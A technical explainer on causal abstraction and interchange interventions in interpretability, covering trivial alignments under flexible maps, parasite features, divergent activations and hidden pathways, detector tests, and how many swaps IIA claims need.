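- Different inputs always produce different activations, so every layer keeps all the information about the input. The authors prove that transformers almost certainly meet this condition at random initialisation, ignoring rounding errors.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
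- The network is large enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the order in which the high-level model computes them, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

The last assumption is necessary because swapping an input with itself leaves the network's answer unchanged, so if that answer is wrong, the swap fails under every map.

### How the proof builds the map

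Take the network that adds three numbers and the hypothesis that one layer holds P = X + Y. The proof constructs the map for that layer roughly as follows:

1. For the activations that ordinary runs produce, define the map so that every coordinate has a different value for every input. There are more than enough real numbers to do this for a countable set of inputs. Each coordinate now works as a code that identifies the whole input.
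2. Swap the coordinate assigned to P. The mixed list contains the source's code in that coordinate and the base's code in the others. No ordinary run produces this combination, so step 1 has not yet fixed what the inverse map does with it.
3. Use the two codes to look up the base and the source, and work out the high-level model's prediction. Then define the inverse map so that it turns the mixed list into activations that make the network output this prediction.

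The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because the network is continuous, small changes to these activations leave the output the same, so there are enough of them to give each mixed list a different one.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source, intervening through this map makes the network output 12, as X + Y predicts. Intervening through a second map, built for Y + Z, makes it output 15. Both hypotheses score 100% on the same network, regardless of which two numbers it adds first.

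The map in this proof is effectively a table that lists the right output for every pair of inputs. After a swap, the network only converts the table's entry into an answer. By design, the proof also uses divergent activations for the mixed lists, because the ordinary ones are already in use.

### Learned maps in a small network

The paper tested whether training could produce such maps in practice by comparing three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best ones to swap. The linear map is a rotation, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. Adding layers or widening them makes it more flexible.

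They began with hierarchical equality, a task from the original DAS experiments that involves comparing two pairs of objects, and mainly tested the same high-level model as those experiments. Each object is a list of four numbers, and the network has three layers of 16 neurons.

IIA dropped sharply in the third layer with linear maps, as in the original experiments, but was nearly perfect in all three layers with a ten-layer RevNet. The drop with linear maps suggests that the variables are hard to separate by the third layer, but the RevNet results do not indicate this.

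In the same network before training, the most complex RevNet reached over 80% IIA in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too.

The map reached 80% on swaps it had not trained on, so it did not simply memorise a list of pairs. A random layer scrambles its input but keeps the information in it, and the RevNet could use its 1.28 million training examples to learn to compare the objects itself. A map that learns this comparison can also work on new inputs of the same kind.

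### Networks with a known algorithm

Another experiment used networks trained to follow a particular algorithm. The input has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then combines the results with "or". The other, And-Or, checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair does, then combines the results with "and".

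The table shows IIA in the second layer, where the training had placed the variables. A map that did nothing would score about 50%.

| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | About 100% | About 75% |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| And-Or | Linear | About 65% | About 100% |
| And-Or | RevNet | 100% | 100% |

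Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, and RevNets could not distinguish the two. This is good evidence for restricting the map, because the authors knew the right answer. However, their training method had put the variables in fixed groups of neurons, where a linear map could easily find them. Networks trained in the usual way may store variables in ways that make them harder for a linear map to find.

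### The indirect object task in Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout their training. The experiment used four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Its high-level model had one true/false variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task.

RevNets reached 100% IIA in untrained models of all four sizes. They also aligned the two smaller models after training, but less accurately than before. The authors suggest that small models' activations point in similar directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract information. If so, the score depended more on how easily the map could extract the input than on whether the model could do the task.

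The authors tracked IIA throughout the largest model's training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. A linear map approached 100% only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which the authors take as a sign that even these maps may partly learn the task.

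A local test includes an ordinary run on the new input, which helps to expose an untrained network. Here the network only has to choose between two names, so an untrained one would pass this check on a single input about half the time by luck. Over many inputs, its errors would be obvious.

Failing to find an alignment with a flexible map is not strong evidence that none exists, either. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the RevNet's loss barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of its training, then suddenly dropped. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that no alignment existed.

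### What happened with new names

In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. The authors therefore repeated the test on the largest model, with no names shared between the training and test sentences. They could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the RevNet still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

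The map for the untrained model had presumably learned how to handle particular names. A trained model can represent the order of the names regardless of which names they are, so a map that uses this representation also works for new names.

In hierarchical equality, by contrast, testing on new objects did not reveal that the network was untrained. Held-out inputs are a useful control only if they differ from the training inputs in something the map might have relied on. In a local test, a new sentence about familiar people is therefore much weaker evidence than one about people whose names never appeared during fitting.

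### Fixing the map before the test

The danger of refitting is clearest from a hypothesis that the RevNets mostly failed to align. In this version of hierarchical equality, the network's only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object. After training on 1.28 million examples, IIA stayed near 50% and did not exceed 55% even on the training examples. But a RevNet trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those same examples.

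A local test with 20 reference inputs has only 40 swaps. If a RevNet can fit 1,000 examples of a hypothesis that it cannot align in general, refitting it on those 40 swaps would almost guarantee a pass. Linear maps have less freedom but can have the same problem. A single direction among Llama's 4,096 activations has 4,095 adjustable numbers, far more than the 40 swaps.

Freezing the map prevents this, but a frozen map may still compute the variable by itself, as the RevNet apparently did in the untrained equality network. A researcher should therefore also decide which kinds of map to allow before seeing any results. Otherwise, they can always switch to a more flexible map until the new input passes.

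Another safeguard is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, with the same kind of map, training examples and reference inputs. Suppose the new input passes 18 of 20 swaps in the trained network. Those passes are almost no evidence for the hypothesis if the input also passes 17 of 20 in the untrained copy. They are much stronger evidence if it passes only 10 there, about what guessing would give for a yes/no variable. Wu and colleagues ran a control of this kind on a LLaMA with random weights.

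### Does the theorem make causal abstraction trivial?

The paper describes the map in its proof as a form of extreme overfitting. It notes that the theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn the map from limited data, or whether the map would work on unseen inputs. It concludes that causal abstraction needs an additional assumption about how networks store information.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that simple definitions of "implementing a computation" are trivial because too many physical systems satisfy them. Geiger and his co-authors accept that with unrestricted maps, networks that meet the theorem's assumptions implement every algorithm for their task. They still consider this a useful minimal definition of implementation,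 because the map lets someone control the network's output predictably.

They argue that not every such implementation is a good explanation, since an explanation should also help to predict behaviour in new situations. If we think a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair for sameness, we would expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. If the child fails, the hypothesis was at best true of a narrower task. Testing a frozen alignment on a new input applies the same standard to a network.

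Geiger and colleagues also say that the necessary maps were strikingly difficult to find, and that even RevNets could not learn them. That is true of the hypothesis about the first object, but RevNets learned nearly perfect maps for several other hypotheses, including in untrained language models. The difficulty of finding a map is therefore not enough to prevent near-perfect scores in untrained networks.

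They do not propose one class of maps for every system. Linear maps are a reasonable starting point because later layers can easily read linearly stored information. They know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks. A local test that allows only linear maps could therefore reject a correct hypothesis if the variable is stored non-linearly.

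Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give a more general reason for fixing the rules in advance. To test a causal model, we need to say which actions count as interventions on which variables. If an action counts as "setting P" only when it has the effect the model predicts, the model can never be wrong. A map fitted to produce the right outputs is nearly as circular unless it is then tested on swaps that were not used in the fitting.

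### Linear maps can pass for the wrong reason

Even with linear maps, a pass on held-out inputs can be spurious. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with the rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, which no competent model of English should follow. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "the woman next to the counter" with "are".

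Suppose a model's activations contain one direction that separates men from women and a second, perpendicular direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. On the first, "man" is −1 and "woman" is +1. On the second, the two sentences have the same value, because both subjects are singular. The source (woman) and the base (man) therefore differ by (2, 0). A swap along the diagonal between the two directions, u = (1, 1)/√2, changes the base by

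uuᵀ(2, 0) = (1, 1)

The swap has turned part of the gender difference into a push towards a plural verb. If the push is strong enough, the model writes "are", as the false hypothesis predicts. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can create one whenever two such directions exist and the inputs are separated clearly enough, and they give stricter conditions under which rotations can too.

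They found this parasite in Pythia-1b using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. The same kind of map also aligned the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, the variable that was hard to locate in the BlackboxNLP competition. Both alignments worked on held-out inputs and did better than rotations alone.

The carried 1 is a plausible variable, so readers could easily have mistaken its high score for a discovery. When the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace from Llama's activations, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing random subspaces of the same size. Llama evidently does not depend much on this subspace to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

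In a further test, they linked the same information about carrying to changing the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as a way of adding. Another control for a local test could therefore be to fit the same kind of map to a deliberately absurd hypothesis and run it on the new input. Testing an untrained network may not reveal a parasite, because training can produce the directions that the parasite combines.

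### Several explanations can pass at once

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that conflicting hypotheses can all score 100% even without flexible maps. The authors trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate variables of two XOR algorithms. They found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

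In similar networks, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 with hidden layers of two neurons to 3,700 with hidden layers of five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer perfect alignments, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

These counts treat the same algorithm at two different sites as two explanations, so the 159 alignments are not 159 different algorithms. Apart from a small amount of added noise, XOR has only four inputs, which give 16 ordered pairs on which a wrong hypothesis could fail. A task with more inputs offers more chances to rule hypotheses out, but nobody can list every alignment in a large network, so we don't know how much this reduces the problem.

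Even when the algorithm is settled, the location of a variable can remain uncertain. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under interventions is not enough to establish where the variables are.

A new input can help researchers choose between alignments that have all passed so far. Suppose one frozen alignment for X + Y and another for Y + Z both score 100% on the reference inputs. A researcher can run both on a new sum and drop whichever fails. If both pass, either can be used to predict or control the network's answers, but the scores are not evidence that the network adds X and Y first.

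## Swaps that create activations no ordinary input produces

An alignment can hold for a new input and still fail a swap on that input, because the swap combines parts of two runs into a state that may never occur on an ordinary input. Such a divergent activation takes the later layers outside their usual range, so the output may be poor evidence of how the network handles ordinary inputs.

This can easily happen with the three-number sums. Suppose the layer that holds P = X + Y also holds X and Y separately. Copying P from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) leaves the layer with X = 1, Y = 2 and P = 9, a combination that no input produces. The hypothesis about P is true in this network, yet every informative swap on P makes it inconsistent with X and Y.

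### Why mixing two natural states can leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of the first input into the second gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

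√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 41% further out than any natural activation. Swaps can avoid such cases only if every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

DAS rotates the activations before the swap, but it similarly requires that values in the swapped subspace can combine freely with the rest of the rotated activations. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that looks for subspaces with little information about each other, and argues that their values can then be recombined more or less freely. P's value can't be recombined this way if the rest of the layer still holds X and Y.

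The proof shows that some swaps must leave the natural range, but not how far outside it typical swaps go. Grant and colleagues therefore measured three methods: Boundless DAS in the Alpaca setting, adding average differences in Llama 3 8B, and reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder in the same model. They compared the altered activations with the natural ones each method was meant to reproduce, mainly using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance exceeded the baseline distance between sets of natural activations. They point out that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, since some divergence has no effect on the computation.

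### A unit that is silent on every natural input

A small network from the same paper shows how divergence can mislead. Its four activations h₁ to h₄ feed three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs.

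To turn B into A, the researcher adds the average A activations minus the average B activations, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | h₁ to h₄ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
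| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches succeed, so the answers alone don't distinguish them. In case 1, the answer changes only through u₃, which is zero on all four natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. In case 2, the answer changes through u₁, which also produces A on a natural input.

As a check, they move the patched activations to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. The answer returns to B, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the change. But the check also undoes the change in case 2, which did not use the hidden unit. Both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A inputs, where all three units are zero. An average of natural states can be unnatural, so losing the effect doesn't prove that a hidden pathway produced it.

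This example adds a mean difference, so it is not an interchange intervention. Copying individual activations from an A input into a B input never activates u₃ here. Copying h₁ from the first A input into the second gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which sets u₃ to 1, but the answer is A either way.

Grant and colleagues also construct an interchange that misleads. The network computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2

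and its answer depends on whether y is positive. On natural inputs, h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base, with y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, with y = −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, as if h₂ carried the answer. The swap also passes with the roles reversed, so testing both directions would not expose the mistake. Copying h₁ and h₂ together would, because y would stay at 1. The authors think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

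### Changes that appear only in some contexts

A patch can also seem fine in every context that a researcher tries and change the answer in another. To show this, Grant and colleagues give the first network a third answer, C, and a context value c that comes from elsewhere in the input. The network now chooses the highest of three scores, with ties going to the earlier letter:

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
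B: 0.25
C: u₃ + c − 1

In the patched case 1, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. If c is 0.5, the network answers A as intended. If c is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the network answers C. Without the patch, u₃ would be zero and the network would answer C only if c exceeded 1.25. The patch has moved the network closer to giving an unrelated answer, but this changes the output only in some contexts.

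In a local test with x as the base, x supplies the context. An alignment could pass on all the reference inputs because their contexts resemble c = 0.5, but fail on x because x's context resembles c = 0.9. The ordinary run on x might still use the variable exactly as the hypothesis describes.

### When divergence does no harm

If the next layer uses only the sum h₁ + h₂, adding 3 to h₁ and subtracting 3 from h₂ doesn't change its result, though the new pair of values may be one that no input produces. Such changes make up the layer's null space. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any change that leaves the final output the same on all the inputs of interest. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a quantity, replacing 0.2 with 5 doesn't affect their result, even if 5 never occurs alongside the other activations.

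Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that the last layer cancels doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it could invalidate a claim about a unit between the intervention and that layer. Someone who only wants to control the output may not care whether an intervention uses a hidden pathway, but this matters a great deal when local IIA is used to check causal abstraction, because the hypothesis is about how the network itself arrives at its answers.

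Grant and colleagues propose a practical test for whether a patched activation's divergence from natural activations is harmless. The researcher estimates the natural range around the patched activation from its nearest natural neighbours and isolates the part that lies outside this range. The researcher then adds that part to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. Grant and colleagues warn that the test can miss changes that appear only in some contexts, and they have no general method for identifying harmful divergence.

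### The dispute over dormant directions

The debate about hidden pathways in DAS began with Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They note that a swap along a direction can change the output only if the source and base differ along it and later layers respond to it. A learned direction can get these two properties from different components:

- A disconnected component differs between inputs, but nothing in later layers responds to it.
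- A dormant component has about the same value on all ordinary inputs, but later layers would respond if it changed.

Swapping along the diagonal between the disconnected and dormant components then works much like the parasite feature in Pythia. The difference in the disconnected component changes the dormant one.

Their toy network turns an input x into three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and computes y = 2h₂ + h₃, so the output equals x. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The second swap leaves h₃ unchanged, although h₃ normally carries the input to the output.

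Makelov and colleagues then used DAS to look for a single direction in GPT-2 small that encodes the name position in the indirect object task. They searched the MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. They also searched the residual stream at that layer, which adds up the outputs of all the layers so far.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's average preference for the right name, measured by the difference in log-odds. At 100%, the average preference is gone. The last column is IIA, since each swap should make the model choose the other name.

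| What the swap copies | Preference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected component | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the component that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream hardly depends on that component, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the name position. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so there they defined the component as the part that three important attention heads do not respond to. The MLP direction still worked on test sentences with new names, objects, places and templates,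 so held-out data did not reveal the problem. DAS could find an even more effective direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

Makelov and colleagues call the result in the MLP an interpretability illusion. The developers of DAS objected to that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They see these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They argue that activations will naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a good explanation need not avoid those directions.

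They also apply the test for an illusion to h₃ in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the right direction. Increasing h₃ by 2 and reducing h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of h₃ lies in the null space of the output. Without that part, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h₃ would also be an illusion.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. A standard swap along a direction uses a vector of length 1, which would restore the full output of 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 at length 1, and at reduced length it gives 2.6, more than h₃ does. Either way, the test fails to pick out h₃ in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy example, because rotating the hidden activations can make the two directions exchange roles. They argue that this matters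 less in real models, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They reproduced the IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, but regard 4% as a failure to find the variable. They add that the log-odds measure can show a 50% effect when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues consider a 50% effect important because three such components together could change the answer.

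In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this encourages overfitting and only tests whether a direction can reproduce the source's answer.

The objection is strong for anyone who uses IIA to judge alignments, because the MLP direction would never have passed. Swapping a whole activation vector at one site produces only activations that real inputs also produce, but swapping part of one can produce activations that no real input does, although Wu and colleagues say that interchange interventions stay within the natural range. In the toy network, every natural state has the form (x, 0, x), so the swap on h₃ and the swap on the diagonal both leave that range. In Grant and colleagues' terms, the h₃ swap is harmless to a claim about the output because h₁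 has no effect, while the diagonal swap activates a dormant unit.

Swapping the whole vector is a useful comparison because it involves no learned direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) makes this comparison at 18,221 sites in six small models. At 16,489 of them, swapping along DAS directions changed the output significantly more than swapping the whole vector did. At 4,300 sites, the DAS swap had an effect although swapping the whole vector had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the change from replacing the entire input.

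Swapping part of a vector can have more effect than swapping all of it if the remaining parts counteract the change. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual training loss, which keeps rewarding DAS for larger effects. When they trained DAS to match the effect of swapping the whole vector, its effect was close to that target. An unusually large effect is therefore not evidence that DAS has isolated a variable more cleanly. This applies to the residual stream direction too, since its effect of 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

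### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

Measuring how well a detector works on hidden pathways requires knowing where they are. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways were inactive on all the benchmark prompts, so the models' ordinary answers stayed the same. If an intervention succeeded but no longer worked when the researchers disabled the added pathways, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

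DAS readily used these pathways. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on them when the easier-to-detect kinds were present during training. In GPT-2, the share was only 0.2–7% on a task about singular and plural verbs, where the natural signal was stronger.

Liu and Chen found that distance from natural activations was poor at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. For distance to the nearest natural activation, the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. In many cases, the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a smaller shift in the activations can change the answer through a hidden pathway. The AUC for Grant and colleagues' test for harmlessness ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

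These results are evidence against simple distance rules. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, flags patched activations that are far from the natural average. It labels them pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect. A swap that changes the answer will usually meet this threshold, whether it uses a hidden pathway or the normal mechanism.

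Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. After the intervention, they limited every later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The AUC was 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in only some of these cases.

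In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. The exception was a version of DAS kept away from the most obvious directions. In Qwen, about 30% of its successes on the verb task depended on such neurons, though the cause is unconfirmed because there was no planted pathway. The low rate for standard interventions is evidence only against pathways that push neurons out of range. Among successes through planted pathways, the same check detected 80–94% of those that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept them within range.

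### Training alignments to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues' proposed remedy adds a penalty to DAS. For each swap, it takes natural inputs that already have the variable values the swap should produce and averages their activations. If a swap on the sums should produce P = 9 and Z = 3, suitable inputs include (4, 5, 3) and (3, 6, 3). With h′ for the patched activation and h* for this average, the penalty is

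½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½cos(h′, h*)

The penalty's first term grows with the distance between the two vectors, and its second term shrinks as their directions align. In the Alpaca setting, giving this penalty a small weight reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Few of the existing prompts had the required combinations of values, so the authors had to generate more. The ReLU network also shows a limitation of using averages, since the average of its two A inputs gets the answer B.

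Their numerical comparison uses artificial activations for ten classes, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions. For this comparison, they replaced the usual DAS loss with the penalty, applied only to the subspaces aligned with variables.

| Training loss | Divergence | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Penalty only | 0.007 | 99.9% |

Divergence fell by more than three-quarters while IIA stayed nearly the same. In another synthetic experiment, the authors trained alignments on closely spaced classes and tested them on widely spaced ones, and vice versa. Training with the penalty gave better IIA on the held-out classes.

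Higher divergence during training also predicted worse transfer across 30 training runs, accounting for 73% of the variation in IIA (R² = 0.73). On the fitted line, IIA falls by about 3.4 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in divergence, so the difference between 0.032 and 0.007 would correspond to less than one point. The runs mix three kinds of training loss, which could affect transfer in other ways. All the transfer results are synthetic, and nobody has yet shown that the penalty helps a frozen alignment work on unfamiliar prompts in a language model.

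Liu and Chen tried a related penalty that keeps the later layers' activations close to natural ones. On the pronoun task, for GPT-2 with easier-to-detect pathways, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the model's genuine subspace, at least 92% of the remaining successes used hidden pathways.

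### Explaining a failed swap on a new input

Suppose a frozen alignment for the sums fails on a new input x = (2, 7, 4), which the network answers correctly. The network may have stored P somewhere other than L. It may have put P at L as usual but stopped reading it from there. Or the variable may be in order and the swap may have failed because it created an unnatural state. Several measurements can help separate these explanations:

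| Measurement | P has moved to another site | Later layers no longer read P at L | The patched state is unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use x as the source | Usually fails | Passes | May fail |
| Use x as the base | Output stays at 13 | Output stays at 13 | Output may be an unexpected number |
| Copy P from a reference with the same total into x | Output stays at 13 | Output stays at 13 | Output may change |
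| Use references that closely match x | Still fails | Still fails | Should fail less often |

For the third measurement, a suitable reference is (3, 6, 1), which also has a total of 9, so the swap should leave the output at 13. If the output changes, either the mixed state has disturbed the run or the subspace carries something besides P, such as X.

The fourth measurement reduces the contradictions within the patched state. The reference (2, 3, 4) has the same X and Z as x, so copying its total of 5 conflicts only with Y. The reference (4, 1, 9) also has a total of 5 but differs from x in all three numbers. If swaps from the first kind of reference pass and those from the second kind fail, an unnatural combination is a plausible cause of the failures.

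Swapping the whole activation vector tests whether the site still holds P. With x as the source, all the values at that site come from a single real run. If this swap passes and the frozen subspace fails, the site probably still holds P. The whole vector may also carry the finished answer, so the reference should have a different Z from x to make the predicted answer different from 13. Even after a pass, P may have moved to another subspace, or the smaller swap may have created an unnatural mixture. To find out which, a researcher could fit a new alignment on other inputs that resemble x, freeze it and test it on x.

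Liu and Chen's check, which limits every later neuron to its natural range, could provide more direct evidence. If a failed swap passes under these limits, unusual activity probably caused the failure. However, they tested this procedure only on successful interventions, and later layers can sometimes compensate for the limits. The ranges also need to suit x, which a researcher can check by first applying them to the ordinary run on x. If the answer changes from 13, the ranges are too narrow for this input.

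Successful swaps on x need the same check, since the predicted answer can come from a hidden pathway that is inactive in the ordinary run on x.

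## How many swaps a claim needs

A score from a few swaps is only an estimate, even without hidden pathways or unnatural states. The invented sum (2, 7, 4) passed 18 of 20 swaps as the source, but another 20 references might have given 15 passes, or 20. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to bound this uncertainty for any score between 0 and 1 averaged over random tests, including IIA.

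The researcher first has to specify the two distributions that the average is taken over. One supplies the base inputs, and the other, the intervention distribution, supplies the sources and the choice of variables to swap. For a local score, the new input x stays fixed and only the references are random, so the margin of error applies only to x.

### The margin around an average

The simplest margin comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If a researcher draws n independent swaps, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true IIA is no further from the observed one than

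ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. Solving for n gives the number of swaps:

| Margin | Swaps at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |

The main Alpaca tests used 1,000 swaps, which gives a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The three-point falls that Wu and colleagues measured on changed prompts are smaller than that, so they could be due to chance.

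With 20 swaps, the margin is 30 points. Exact binomial intervals, which also suit pass/fail results, are narrower. For 18 passes out of 20, the interval for the true score is 68% to 99%, and for nine passes it is 23% to 68%. Twenty swaps can therefore reveal a serious failure, but they can't distinguish an alignment that works 70% of the time from one that works 95% of the time.

Fewer swaps are enough when none of them fail. If the true IIA were below 95%, the chance of n passes in a row would be below 0.95ⁿ, which drops under 5% at n = 59. So 59 passes out of 59 support an IIA of at least 95%, 299 out of 299 support at least 99%, and 20 out of 20 support only 86%. A researcher who allows one failure needs 93 swaps for the 95% claim and has to set that number beforehand.

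These formulas assume that every swap uses a fresh pair of inputs. Testing all pairs from a small set breaks this assumption, because each input appears in many swaps. In the Gemma experiment, Li and colleagues ran 261,632 swaps on only 512 prompts. If those swaps were independent, the margin would be 0.3 points. Hoeffding's version for averages over all pairs counts 512 inputs as 256 independent pairs, which gives a margin of 8.5 points. The 0.3-point margin would be wrong for any claim about prompts outside the 512. A claim about only those 512 needs no margin, since the researchers tested every pair.

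### Several regions, or many single inputs

Each region that a researcher wants to certify needs its own sample. Ten regions with a margin of 0.05 take 7,380 swaps, and each of the ten intervals has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all ten together, the researcher can divide δ by ten, which takes 1,199 swaps per region and 11,990 in total.

Certifying individual inputs takes more swaps. An input must pass 59 swaps as source and 59 as base to support a claim of at least 95% accuracy in each direction, so 100 new inputs need 11,800 swaps. If the true scores were all just under 95%, about ten of the 200 results (two per input) would still be perfect by luck. Making even one such mistake unlikely takes 162 swaps per direction for each input, or 32,400 in total.

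A claim about most inputs in a region needs fewer swaps. Suppose the researcher draws 92 inputs at random, tests each with 20 fresh references in both directions, and sees no failures. These 3,680 swaps support the claim that at least 95% of the region's inputs have both local scores at 95% or above. But an alignment with a true IIA of 99.9% would pass all 3,680 swaps only about 3% of the time, so in practice the researcher would have to allow some failures and draw a larger sample.

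The same correction applies when choosing among sites. If someone scores 50 combinations of layer and token position and reports the highest IIA, that score may be high partly by chance, so an ordinary 95% interval around it is too optimistic. Dividing δ by 50 corrects for this, as does testing the chosen site on new swaps.

### Stopping early

Researchers often look at the results while a test is running. Suppose a researcher plans 59 swaps, sees one failure, and runs 34 more because one failure in 93 would also support a claim of 95%. Either plan alone has less than a 5% chance of certifying an alignment whose true IIA is exactly 95%. Allowing this extension raises the chance to 7.5%, and further extensions would raise it again.

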